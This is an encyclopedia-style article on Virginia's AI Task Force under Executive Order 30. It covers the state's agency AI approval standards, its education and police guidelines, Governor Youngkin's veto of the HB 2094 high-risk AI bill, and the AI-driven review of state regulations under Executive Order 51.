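# Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Task Force under Executive Order 30

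## The 2023 directive, Executive Order 30 and the rules for agencies, schools and police (2023 to 2024)

The Artificial Intelligence Task Force was a panel of outside experts that advised Virginia's state government on AI during the last fifteen months of Governor Glenn Youngkin's term. Youngkin, a Republican, called for it in Executive Order 30 (EO 30), which he signed on January 18, 2024. The Task Force had twelve members at its launch and no power to make or enforce rules. Much of its advice was on rules that state officials had already written for agencies and schools, some of which predated the order.

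### What a governor can order

As chief executive under Article V of the state constitution, Virginia's governor can issue written orders that executive branch agencies, such as the Department of Transportation and the State Police, must follow. Rules for private businesses and any new spending require a statute from the General Assembly, the state legislature. EO 30 could therefore affect companies only through their dealings with the state. The law firm Woods Rogers told clients in *Overview of Virginia's AI Executive Order* that suppliers and contractors might be affected. Early coverage was sometimes unclear about the order's reach. WTOP's *Va. Gov. Youngkin signs executive order implementing guidelines on use of AI* (2024) described it as putting guidelines into "state schools and businesses".

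The General Assembly has its own bodies that monitor AI. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) audits the executive branch, and the Joint Commission on Technology and Science studies new technology and recommends rules. The latter's leader, legislator Cliff Hayes, told the public broadcaster WHRO (2026) that lawmakers had decided years earlier to strengthen AI oversight. But in June 2025, WHRO (2025) still described a patchwork of AI rules with no comprehensive law.

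Two offices in the executive branch did most of the work on EO 30. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) supplies computers, networks and security to 65 agencies and oversees their technology projects and purchases, according to JLARC's *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025). Its head is the state's Chief Information Officer (CIO), at that time Bob Osmond. The Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) was much smaller, with four staff at the end of the administration, according to its *End of Administration Report* (2026). Youngkin created ORM in July 2022 and appointed Andrew Wheeler, who had run the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Trump, to lead it. The Virginia Senate had just refused to confirm Wheeler for a cabinet post (Schulte, 2023, *ORM, VITA to establish use standards, look for testing opportunities*). ORM's main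 business was cutting regulation and making agencies do a cost-benefit analysis of every new rule, and the AI standards would also require agencies to weigh costs and benefits.

### Executive Directive 5

Youngkin started the work on September 20, 2023 with Executive Directive 5, *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2023). He wrote that policymakers elsewhere were trying to establish guardrails, but "the pace is too slow". He gave ORM until December 15 to deliver recommendations in coordination with the CIO and the relevant Secretariats, the cabinet offices that oversee groups of agencies.

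ORM, a small office, had twelve weeks to complete a long list of tasks. With the Attorney General's office, it was to review existing law on matters such as privacy and intellectual property. With the Department of Education and the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia (SCHEV), it was to plan guidelines against cheating, look into AI tutoring and bring AI into computing courses. It also had to find uses for AI in government, assess how these would affect state employees' jobs, identify industries that might benefit, and study with the Department of Energy how much electricity all of this would need. The most concrete request was for uniform technical, educational and legal standards, and for policy standards on when agencies may use AI.

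Schulte noted that Connecticut had already passed a similar law, which required an inventory of the AI systems its agencies used and continuing assessments of them from February 2024. Youngkin's executive action was quicker than passing a law, but a later governor could revoke it without the legislature.

VITA had already drafted its technical standard for AI on August 4, almost seven weeks before the directive. It revised the draft that month after comments from the consulting firm Gartner, and again in November after public comment. The policy standards are dated January 17, 2024, one day before Youngkin signed EO 30, so the order mostly gave force to documents that staff had just finished. The order's main directives have no counterpart to the legal standards, but the order added police standards, which the 2023 directive had not mentioned.

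### Executive Order 30, part by part

The first two parts of the order, as published by the Virginia Governor's Office, concern agencies. Part I requires VITA to publish policy standards covering ethics, the business case for AI, approval, disclaimers, outside vendors and citizens' data. Part II requires it to publish technical standards, which apply to new and existing systems, AI inside other software, and anything a contractor builds for an agency. Both parts require all executive branch agencies to follow the standards.

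According to Woods Rogers' summary, the order's other main directives put the Education Guidelines into effect, require standards for state law enforcement and model standards for local police by October 2024, and establish the Task Force. JLARC's list of duties under the order also says that two cabinet secretaries must examine safeguards to protect children from online predators.

Accounts of the Task Force clause differ slightly. VCCS's *Governor Youngkin's Executive Order on AI*, a summary from the state's community college system, describes the Task Force as overseeing implementation. ALEC, an association of conservative state legislators, mentions only "ongoing recommendations", and JLARC describes the role in nearly the same words, adding that the recommendations would also cover agencies' AI pilots. The order's introduction likewise refers to experts who would give "ongoing advice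 and assistance". In its *Overview of the AI Task Force*, ORM, which ran the group, promised recommendations twice a year. The advisory reading is better supported, because VITA and the Secretariats were responsible for approving particular AI systems and the Task Force had no part in that process.

The Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced $600,000 for pilot projects that would "evaluate the effectiveness of these new standards". The money was in Youngkin's proposed budget, which still needed the legislature's vote. Later summaries, including the community colleges' own, describe it as already allocated. One of the EO 30 pilots grew into the AI review of state regulations that Youngkin extended by Executive Order 51 in 2025.

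### How an agency gets an AI system approved

Two VITA documents governed agencies from the start: the *Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which JLARC credits to ORM, and the technical standard, *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* (2023). Together they take an agency through roughly these steps.

It starts with ethical rules that require an agency to document its AI models, have people check the results for bias and unintended consequences, and keep "blackbox" AI, meaning systems whose workings nobody can explain, out of "any decision-making or approval processes". A literal reading of the last rule would keep large language models out of any decision about a permit or a benefit, even as an aid, because developers cannot fully explain how such a model arrives at a given answer.

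Next the agency makes a business case. The system has to produce a positive outcome for citizens, such as shorter waits or lower costs, and be the best available solution, so the agency must first examine other technologies and processes. The comparison should include a regulatory impact analysis that quantifies costs and benefits, a requirement that reflects ORM's influence.

The agency then enters the system in a registry that VITA maintains. The technical standard lists eleven fields, including the system's purpose, sensitivity, model architecture, algorithm and data sets. The entry should also make clear whether the AI will recommend something to a user or decide on the user's behalf.

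Approval under the 2024 policy starts with the agency's IT representative and its information security officer, then goes to VITA and the CIO, and then to the agency's Secretariat. The Secretary of Administration and the governor's chief counsel together review the ethical issues. ORM's closing report gives a shorter chain of CIO, agency head and Secretariat. The policy's sequence does not include the agency head, but an older passage of VITA's *AI frequently asked questions (FAQ)* does. That passage requires the cabinet secretary's approval only for external systems, meaning those that affect or serve the public. Reviewers must consider unlawful discrimination, human oversight, security, cost and whether the developer offers any warranty.

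Once an AI system is running, the agency must disclose it to the public. The agency labels results produced by AI with the words "This decision or output was generated by artificial intelligence", or something similar, and uses a milder version when AI only assisted. If the system makes decisions about citizens, the agency must also explain how it uses AI to reach them, how much people were involved, and how to appeal, where an appeal exists.

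Agencies' remaining duties are to vet suppliers, review the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), give the system only the data it needs, and keep that data no longer than necessary. The two original documents conflict on confidential data. The policy allows it in private systems that only state users can reach, but one clause of the technical standard bars AI systems from using data sets that contain confidential data.

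Suppose the Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services wants a chatbot that tells people which permits they need to sell homemade jam. This example is hypothetical, but ORM did explore a chatbot for a narrow class of permits, such as those for selling food, and ran out of time to launch a pilot.

Because the public would read its answers, the chatbot counts as an external system even if it makes no decisions. The department would have to show why it is better than an improved web page or a staffed phone line. It would register the chatbot as a tool that makes recommendations, then submit it for review by the department's own two reviewers, by VITA and the CIO, and by the Secretariat, as well as for an ethics review. The answers would carry a disclaimer. The data questions would be minor if the chatbot drew only on published permit rules, but much more serious if it asked users for their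 names and business records.

Accuracy would be the hardest part. ORM worried that a chatbot would tell someone to get permits X and Y when the law also requires Z. Nobody can check every answer before a user sees it, so the department would probably have to test the chatbot on sample questions beforehand and keep sampling its answers afterwards. The approval forms can require an agency to describe that plan, but the agency cannot use them to determine how many wrong answers are too many.

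### The version in force now, and how well agencies comply

VITA has since reissued the policy. The latest version, 1.1 of the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), lists a revision date of June 30, 2026, but still has a placeholder for its effective date. The approval chain now ends with the Secretary of Administration, and the agency's own Secretariat, which used to have a vote, is now notified instead. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and before using AI to make a decision about them. Contracts must forbid vendors from training commercial products on citizens' personal information. Agencies must also audit "high-risk" AI systems every year, but the policy doesn't define "high-risk."

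These rules are still in effect, although VITA's page for the *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* now marks EO 30 as rescinded. The 2026 policy cites the CIO's powers under the Code of Virginia as its authority and does not list EO 30, which is probably why the agency rules did not end with the order.

In November 2025 JLARC told lawmakers that the registry was "out of date and incomplete". Some agencies had not reported their AI uses and so had skipped the approval process, though JLARC based this on a small number of interviews and could not say how common it was. VITA had approved 90 of the about 182 uses in the registry on October 31, and 112 by the day of the briefing, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025). Kimberly Sarte of JLARC said that different teams at VITA might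 answer the same question differently. Osmond did not directly address the complaints, but said the state had "come a long way".

The following month JLARC ordered a full study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), and its findings in October 2026 were harsher. Scott (2026) reported in *JLARC* that state government was "falling short" in preparing for AI. The study found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, according to Mirshahi (2026) in *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. It also called for more AI expertise inside government, which Dickens (2026) covered in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government*.

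VITA's own FAQ supports the complaint about clarity. One answer requires formal approval for any official use of AI, including free tools, but another exempts the use of generative AI to summarize public information. An employee who wants to condense a published report with a free chatbot could cite the FAQ either for seeking approval or for going ahead without it. VITA has been trying to help. Its AI page now offers an algorithmic impact assessment, a guidebook on bias and, since October 2026, instructions for a new registry.

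### Schools, colleges and universities

The Education Guidelines cover public education from kindergarten to university and consist of guiding principles, strategies for success, and a list of roles and responsibilities. One principle is that AI can "never replace teachers"; others concern preparing students to use AI responsibly and the danger of biased or discriminatory results. According to Woods Rogers, those with a role include 131 local school divisions and the governing boards of every public college and university. The Department of Education's responsibilities included toolkits and workshops for training, and the recommended strategies included professional development for teachers, according to Government Technology's *Virginia Governor Signs Another Executive Order on AI*.

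EO 30 requires agencies to follow the VITA standards, but its education guidelines are closer to advice for a school board or a professor. The order's education requirement applies to the Department of Education and SCHEV, which must develop "tools, instructional resources, and support" in consultation with the community college system. VITA's FAQ likewise exempts classroom use and academic research from the AI standards and recommends that teachers follow guidance from the Department of Education or SCHEV. The exemption does not cover administration, so a public university that uses AI to rank applicants, award financial aid or evaluate staff has to register the system and get approval like any other agency.

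Colleges have since taken different approaches. All Virginia News' *JLARC Ordered to Study AI Policies Across Virginia's Colleges and Universities* (2026) reported that the University of Virginia leaves most decisions to instructors, who must state in the syllabus what they permit. In the same article, Leo Lo, the university's dean of libraries, said institutions had been experimenting independently, with little evidence so far on which classroom designs help learning. The article also reported that lawmakers had directed JLARC to draft a model policy for campuses to adapt. Nearly three years after the guidelines came out, legislators evidently thought colleges still lacked a common starting point.

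### Police

EO 30 assigned the job of writing rules for police to the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security, working with the Attorney General's office. The Secretary was to produce standards for state law enforcement, which the governor can bind, and model standards that local departments could choose whether to adopt. Until those standards appeared, the clearest limit was a clause in VITA's technical standard that allows facial recognition only for verifying identity and forbids using it to monitor or track an individual.

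The rules for the state police missed their October 2024 deadline. ORM still promises law enforcement standards "shortly" in its overview of the Task Force, which already names the members. In June 2025 WHRO asked Youngkin's spokesman, Peter Finocchio, why the rules were late and when they would be ready, and got no answer. A spokesperson for Attorney General Jason Miyares said any advice from his office would be privileged.

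ORM's closing report gives a different account, in which the state issued "Law Enforcement Model Guidelines" only "several months" after EO 30, following more consultation. If these are the rules WHRO was asking about, they came more than sixteen months after the order, which is longer than "several months" suggests. ORM may instead have meant only the models for local departments, and the binding standards for state officers may have come later or not at all. The title gives that reading some support, since the order had asked for standards and a police chief may decline to adopt a model guideline.

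## The Task Force begins work and Youngkin vetoes the high-risk AI bill (October 2024 to June 2025)

Youngkin announced the Task Force on October 16, 2024, nine months after EO 30 called for it. Its members were volunteers who would meet at least twice a year, online or in person, with two weeks' notice. The meetings would be open to the public.

According to ORM's overview of the group, the members would advise on five subjects:

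- how agencies were applying the standards and guidelines issued under EO 30, and whether those needed updating
- whether the state's own uses of AI complied with them
- possible legislation on AI
- pilot programs
- developments in AI, including the policies of other governments

The advice was for legislators as well as the governor. The item on legislation became relevant within three months, when a major AI bill came before the General Assembly.

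### Twelve members and a first meeting

The governor's press release, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), put the membership at ten. ORM's overview names twelve people, and its closing report also counts twelve. Neither ORM document explains the difference. Perhaps two people joined after staff had drafted the release.

Two members worked in education: Richard Culatta, chief executive of the International Society for Technology in Education, and Paige Kowalski of the Data Quality Campaign. Three came from technology policy institutes: Zach Graves and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress. The university members were Isi Ero-Johnson, dean of science at Hampton University; Naren Ramakrishnan, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech; and Jamil Jaffer, who taught law at George Mason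 University. The business members were John Bailey, founder of Vestigo Partners; Lori Jennings, founder of Jennings ProSearch; and Zack Kass, an AI adviser who also had a role at the University of Virginia's commerce school. Bill Cleveland, a former vice mayor of Alexandria, was the only member listed for public service.

Judging by those job titles, which may not show members' other experience, nobody represented a police force, a civil rights or consumer group, a labor union, a hospital or an electric utility. The lack of police representation is odd, since the group was supposed to advise on the law enforcement standards. No sitting legislators belonged to the group either. WVTF's *Youngkin announces AI task force as legislators look to regulate new tech* (2024) noted that Senator Lashrecse Aird, who had led the legislature's work on AI since 2020, was not a member.

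The Task Force first met on December 9. ORM's agenda began with EO 30 and the governor's wish to make Virginia a leader in AI. The longest item, "How Virginia Can Win in the AI Space", had six parts, including a favorable regulatory climate, infrastructure and workforce training. A shorter discussion of guardrails covered how to classify risks and which existing laws already applied. The members then turned to education. No bill appears on the agenda, and Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat from Manassas, had not yet filed HB 2094.

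### Where HB 2094 came from

Maldonado's earlier bill, HB 747 of 2024, would also have regulated companies that build or use high-risk AI. It did not pass, and legislators referred it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, where she sat on the AI subcommittee. In November 2024 the commission published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Gates Palissery, a doctoral student working as its consultant. Palissery (2024) suggested regulating private and public AI according to risk, so that spell-checkers would not face the rules meant for software that decides who gets public benefits. Palissery also proposed an advisory committee for the legislature, which could share resources with the governor's Task Force.

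Maldonado had also spent several years working on similar bills with legislators from other states, including Colorado and Connecticut. In Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025), she called EO 30 helpful but wanted requirements that "don't expire depending on who's in office". EO 30 is no longer in force.

Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) records that the House passed the bill 51–47 on February 4, the Senate passed an amended version 21–19 on February 19, and the House accepted the changes 52–46 the next day. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

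### What counted as high-risk

The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), covered AI systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on their own or to be a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether a Virginian got release from prison or court supervision, education, a job, a loan or other financial service, health care, housing, insurance, a marital status or a legal service. The bill did not apply to government bodies, so it would not have covered a parole board's own use of AI, even though release from prison was on the list.

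Whether an AI system was high-risk depended largely on whether its output was a "substantial factor" in a decision. An output qualified only if it could change the outcome and the company used it as the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". A company whose staff seriously considered every recommendation would probably have had no high-risk system. It's less clear whether the act would have covered a company whose staff clicked "approve" on everything. It could be read as covering that company because nobody had given the output meaningful consideration, or as exempting it because any human involvement was enough.

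The bill also excluded systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. An employer using AI to sort résumés before a recruiter reads them might have relied on the last exemption. A separate list excluded 19 technologies, including spreadsheets, self-driving cars, and chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or unlawful content. Even without these exclusions, it was unclear whether the bill covered job applicants. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the bill listed access to employment as a consequential decision but excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of a consumer.

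### Duties, exemptions and penalties

The bill covered developers, the companies that build or substantially modify high-risk AI systems, and deployers, the companies that use them to make decisions. Both would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had to tell customers a system's purpose, limits and known risks of discrimination, how they had tested it, and how to monitor it. They would have had 90 days to update this information after a substantial change. The bill would also have required developers of high-risk generative AI to make synthetic content identifiable, with exceptions for most text and for minor editing.

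The bill would have required more of deployers. Each would have needed a risk management program and had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and before using any significant update. Deployers would also have had to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination, and tell consumers that they were dealing with AI, which of their characteristics the system assessed, and how these mattered to the decision.

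The state would presume that companies had met the corresponding requirements if they followed a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

The bill had wide exemptions, which covered most insurers and many uses of AI in health care. Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders counted as compliant if a regulator's rules already covered their high-risk AI. That clause breaks off in the final text after the words "and such guidance or regulations". The parallel clause for insurers suggests that the missing words required those rules to help prevent algorithmic discrimination. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, singled out an exemption for internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer" as a possible loophole. However, the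 bill required courts to interpret exemptions narrowly, and a company claiming one had to prove that it qualified.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the act. The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was willful, plus legal costs. Before suing, the Attorney General had to consider whether the company could fix the problem, and could give it 45 days to do so. People who thought an AI system had wronged them could not sue under the act, but they kept their rights under older laws.

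### An example: a loan application

Suppose an online personal lender buys a scoring model from a software developer. The model is high-risk because it automatically rejects weak applications. The lender is not a bank or mortgage lender, so it cannot use their exemption, though it might qualify as a bank's service provider.

The developer gives the lender its documentation, which the lender uses to write its impact assessment. An applicant learns at the start that AI will assess her. The model then rejects her application, partly because of spending data the lender bought from another company. The lender must give her the main reasons, explain how the AI contributed, and identify the type of data and its source. She can correct errors and appeal, and a human reviews the appeal if practicable. If the model had used only what she wrote on her application, the lender would have had to give her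 a prompt decision, but not an explanation or an appeal.

If the lender failed to give 200 rejected applicants the required explanation, and a court counted each case separately, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, or $2 million for willful violations. The lender might avoid the act altogether by making a loan officer responsible for seriously reviewing every score, which could benefit applicants if the officer actually did so.

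### How it differed from Colorado's act

Colorado had passed the first broad state law of this kind in 2024, and HB 2094 followed its structure but was narrower. CSIS found that Colorado's act had only two of the Virginia bill's four exclusions for minor or preparatory tasks, and that the Virginia bill gave companies a stronger presumption of compliance for following NIST or similar standards. Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) quoted Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that the Virginia bill, unlike Colorado's law, did not require companies to report directly to the Attorney General or make public disclosures. Her claim about public disclosures is too strong, since the bill required deployers to publish a risk summary. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*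 also found the Virginia bill's trade secret protections clearer than Colorado's.

### The veto message, argument by argument

The bill reached Youngkin on March 11, 2025. Eight days later, a spokesperson said he was still reviewing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). He vetoed it on March 24, the last day he could act. He could instead have returned it with amendments, as Andrews noted in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. An override needed two-thirds of both chambers, and on April 2 the House sustained the veto.

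Youngkin's one-page message, published as *Governor's Veto* (2025), started with EO 30. He wrote that the order had established responsible governance "across the Executive Branch" and had brought together a "highly skilled task force" to work with his administration. This was a weak reason to reject HB 2094, because the bill regulated private companies and excluded government, while the order placed no duties on a lender that sold nothing to the state.

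His argument about existing law was better. He wrote that laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* unequal treatment, so it mostly would not have made new kinds of discrimination illegal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had complained in a letter to Youngkin that legislators never analyzed how the bill fitted with the Virginia Human Rights Act. HB 2094 would mostly have added requirements to prevent discrimination and inform consumers. A rejected borrower has trouble using a discrimination law if she doesn't know that software rejected her or what data it used. Maldonado said after the veto that the bill would have ensured AI "could not be used to discriminate" in areas such as housing and health care. That overstates what a duty of reasonable care can do, but the existing laws Youngkin listed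 did not require the impact assessments and explanations that the bill did.

Youngkin signed a different Maldonado bill that day, HB 2124, the Synthetic Digital Content Act. According to the Transparency Coalition, it extended the law on defamation, slander and libel to AI-generated content, made it a misdemeanor to use such content in crimes involving fraud, and let the person depicted sue. It also required the Attorney General to set up a group to study enforcement. Signing it was consistent with Youngkin's preference for building on existing law, but somewhat at odds with his veto message, which listed libel among the areas the law already covered.

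Youngkin also objected that the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry. The bill was more flexible than that, because it referred to the latest versions of outside standards and let the Attorney General approve equivalents. But deployers would have had to repeat their impact assessments before using any significant update, which was a real problem because some AI products change every few months.

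Youngkin's strongest point concerned small firms and start-ups without legal departments. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025) confirmed that the bill had no revenue threshold or small-business exemption. The U.S. Chamber contrasted this with Virginia's consumer privacy law, which does give small businesses relief. CSIS, which generally considered the bill friendly to industry, also worried that it put more of the burden on deployers than on developers. Its example of a public school struggling with a fifty-page technical standard doesn't work, because the bill excluded government bodies, but a small private landlord or clinic could have had the same trouble. The Attorney General had to consider a company's size only when deciding whether to give it time to fix a violation. An amendment exempting small deployers would have answered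 much of this objection, but Youngkin didn't propose one.

In the rest of the message, Youngkin credited his administration with thousands of new tech jobs and with helping to launch 10,000 start-ups, and warned that the bill would drive away jobs and investment. Business groups had argued the same for weeks. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition, wrote in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (Cardinal News, 2025) that HB 2094 could turn the state from an AI hub into a "ghost town". The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025) feared the bill would hurt data centers.

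These warnings seem exaggerated. The bill protected Virginia residents and applied to any company doing business in the state, so a lender that moved its headquarters to North Carolina would still have been covered when it lent to Virginians. The final version also excluded data storage, networking and web hosting. Some companies might still have decided that Virginia customers weren't worth the paperwork, and some founders might have feared that stricter laws would follow, but nobody had measured how likely that was. The R Street Institute complained in its *Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that no state agency had studied the bill's wider economic effects, but the lack of a study left the bill's supporters without good evidence too.

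Kovacevich had also correctly pointed to second thoughts in Colorado. Governor Jared Polis had signed that state's act with reservations, and legislators later postponed it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed its repeal on May 14, 2026, so it never took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The replacement drops several obligations but keeps requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights, which apply from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Without the veto, Virginia might have been the first state to test such a law in practice.

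Some consumer advocates also welcomed the veto of HB 2094, but because they thought the bill was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that loopholes and exemptions would have made the bill "almost meaningless in practice". Industry's complaint about cost and EPIC's about weakness could both be true, because a careful company might have spent heavily on assessments while a less careful one added a token human reviewer and claimed that the law didn't apply.

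Politics probably mattered as well. Davis Polk noted similarities between Youngkin's reasoning and that of the Trump administration. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and Youngkin wrote that HB 2094 risked stifling the industry "as it is taking off".

### The $30 million figure

Several accounts of the veto include an estimate that compliance would cost nearly $30 million. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, gives the figure between two sentences about Youngkin's reasons, so a reader could easily think it came from him. His veto message contains no cost estimate. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), published the same day, attributes the estimate to unnamed "industry analysts".

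The state didn't produce the number either. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) covers only the Attorney General's office, which expected to need three more staff at $425,475 a year.

The likeliest source is Chamber of Progress, but its figure was ten times higher. Kovacevich put the cost to Virginia's "AI stakeholders" at $290 million, and the trade publication CIO Dive repeated that amount, dating the analysis to February 2025. Someone may have misread $290 million as $29 million and rounded it up, though no document proves this. Neither Kovacevich's article nor CIO Dive's report explains how the group reached its estimate. The estimate is about 17 percent of Kovacevich's $1.71 billion valuation of the state's whole AI sector, a large share for a bill with so many exemptions. Without the method, neither number is much use for judging the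 veto.

### Did the Task Force advise on the bill?

No public record shows that the Task Force advised on HB 2094. Legislation was one of its five subjects, and Youngkin mentioned the group in his veto message, but he did not attribute any opinion on the bill to it. ORM's closing report doesn't mention any such advice either.

The known meeting dates do not show whether the Task Force influenced the veto. The December meeting was four weeks before Maldonado filed HB 2094, and the next meeting with a known date was on June 3, 2025, ten weeks after the veto. In its closing report, ORM counts three public meetings but does not date the third, and no minutes of any of them appear to be public. The third could have fallen during the legislative session, although a twice-yearly schedule makes late 2025 more likely. Individual members may also have given Youngkin's staff their views in private.

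ORM's *Agenda for AI Task Force* (2025), for the June meeting, scheduled members to discuss how Virginia could "win the race to be the top state for AI" and then hear from officials about education, workforce training, cybersecurity and the new project that used AI to review state regulations. It did not list the bill, the veto or the overdue police standards, and this time it had no separate session on guardrails.

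## Using AI to review Virginia's regulations (2025)

When the Task Force heard about the regulatory review pilot in June 2025, the software had been running for about a month. ORM had hired a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, to compare the state's rules with the laws behind them and suggest what agencies could cut. On July 11 Youngkin signed Executive Order 51 (EO 51), which required agencies to respond to those suggestions and to use AI in later reviews. His administration often mentioned the pilot alongside its main claim about deregulation, that it had cut regulatory requirements by more than a third, but agencies had made three-quarters of that cut without AI.

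### From a small contract to an executive order

The governor's press release, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), called this the first time a state had used agentic AI to streamline regulation. Agentic AI is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The pilot began under EO 30. According to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*, Vulcan had a $150,000 contract that ran from May 1 to August 1. The company was only months old. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, said the company had underbid the consulting firm Deloitte by a "factor of 10", according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025).

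In its closing report, ORM wrote that Youngkin issued EO 51 after the pilot had "proved highly successful". It was early to judge the pilot then, since the contract still had three weeks to run. Three days before the order, ORM's director, Reeve Bull, told a conference that the office's results so far had not involved AI, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025).

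Under EO 51, agencies had four weeks to report what they planned to change, according to The Center Square's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. The order's longer-term requirement concerned periodic reviews. State law already made agencies review each regulation every four years, but ORM complained that they often skipped this or approved everything without real analysis. For reviews after December 31, 2025, agencies had to use AI to check:

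- whether a statute authorized the regulation
- whether it duplicated or conflicted with other law
- whether surrounding states had similar rules
- whether shorter wording would achieve the same purpose

The reviews also had to involve people, according to Government Technology's *Virginia to Use Agentic AI to Power Review of Regulations* (2025). The order extended the four-year review cycle to guidance documents, which previously had none. Governor Abigail Spanberger rescinded EO 51 effective July 1, 2026, in *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), so the requirement to use AI lasted only six months. If agencies spread their reviews evenly over four years, about one in eight regulations would have come due in those six months.

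### How the software reviewed a regulation

Vulcan called its product Justinian, after the Byzantine emperor who rewrote Roman law. It gathered Virginia's regulations, state and federal statutes, and court decisions into a database and split the regulations into separate provisions. Thousands of AI agents then worked in parallel to match each provision to the law it is based on, Jones told VPM News in *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025).

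In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Bull explained the next step using a fee as an example. If the statute sets a $100 fee, the fee is mandatory and only the legislature can change it, but if the statute just tells the agency to charge a fee, the amount is discretionary and the agency can lower it. If the agency charges $200 when the statute authorizes $100, or relies on a repealed statute, it may lack authority for the fee and has to fix the regulation.

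The software also looked for overlapping rules and wordy passages, and compared Virginia's rules with other states'. In Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025), Bull gave the example of barbers and cosmetologists, who needed 1,000 hours of training in Virginia when another state might require 800.

AI could also estimate a regulation's costs and benefits. According to Bull, a rough estimate took about 20 seconds, and a fuller one, which involved searching the web for studies, took 15 to 20 minutes. When the tool found no source for a number, it provided a guess and labeled it as one. Officials could use the estimates to make a "heat map" of regulations with high costs or low benefits for closer review.

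Agency staff decided what to do with the suggestions. Youngkin's spokesman, Peter Finocchio, told Fox News that EO 30 required a person to make the final decision. Agencies also generally had to give public notice and take comments before changing a regulation, so the software's recommendations had no legal effect by themselves.

### What the pilot found

ORM published its results on January 16, 2026, the day before Youngkin left office. Vulcan had scanned every guidance document on Town Hall, the state's website for regulations, and the tool usually suggested shortening a document by 10% to 50%. Agencies had started editing many of the documents. Many agencies wanted to do more but told ORM they had run out of time. ORM thought agencies could cut another 20% of the remaining text, or about 2.4 million words.

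The results for regulations are much vaguer. ORM's report does not give the number of contradictions the software found, the number of suggestions agencies accepted, or an error rate. Bull wrote only that the project had identified "a wide variety of additional streamlining opportunities".

ORM described one likely source of errors, incomplete citations in the regulations. Every section of Virginia's administrative code cites at least one statute, but the citations tend to leave out provisions in the state's Budget Act and almost never mention federal requirements. If a regulation charges a $200 fee and cites a statute that allows $100, but the Budget Act has since raised the fee, software that checks only the cited statute would report the fee as illegal. The software could search all of state and federal law instead, but ORM warned that this was very slow and "prone to producing false positives".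 ORM's solution was for agencies to complete their citations, which it expected to take little time.

A related project covered private standards, such as model building codes, that become binding when a regulation refers to them. ORM found 476 of these documents in the administrative code, 42% of them without a link. People had to pay to read some of them, even though they were legally required to follow them. An AI vendor built a tool to find the requirements in each document and identify which ones belonged in the regulation itself, but the work began too late to cover all the documents.

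### How much of the reduction came from AI?

Youngkin's deregulation drive began in January 2022 with a directive to cut at least 25% of the regulations that state and federal law did not mandate. The next year, ORM issued a guide to counting requirements, which it defined as anything someone "shall" or "must" do, or must not do, under a regulation. By January 2026, ORM had counted 119,784 of 335,511 requirements as streamlined, or 35.7%.

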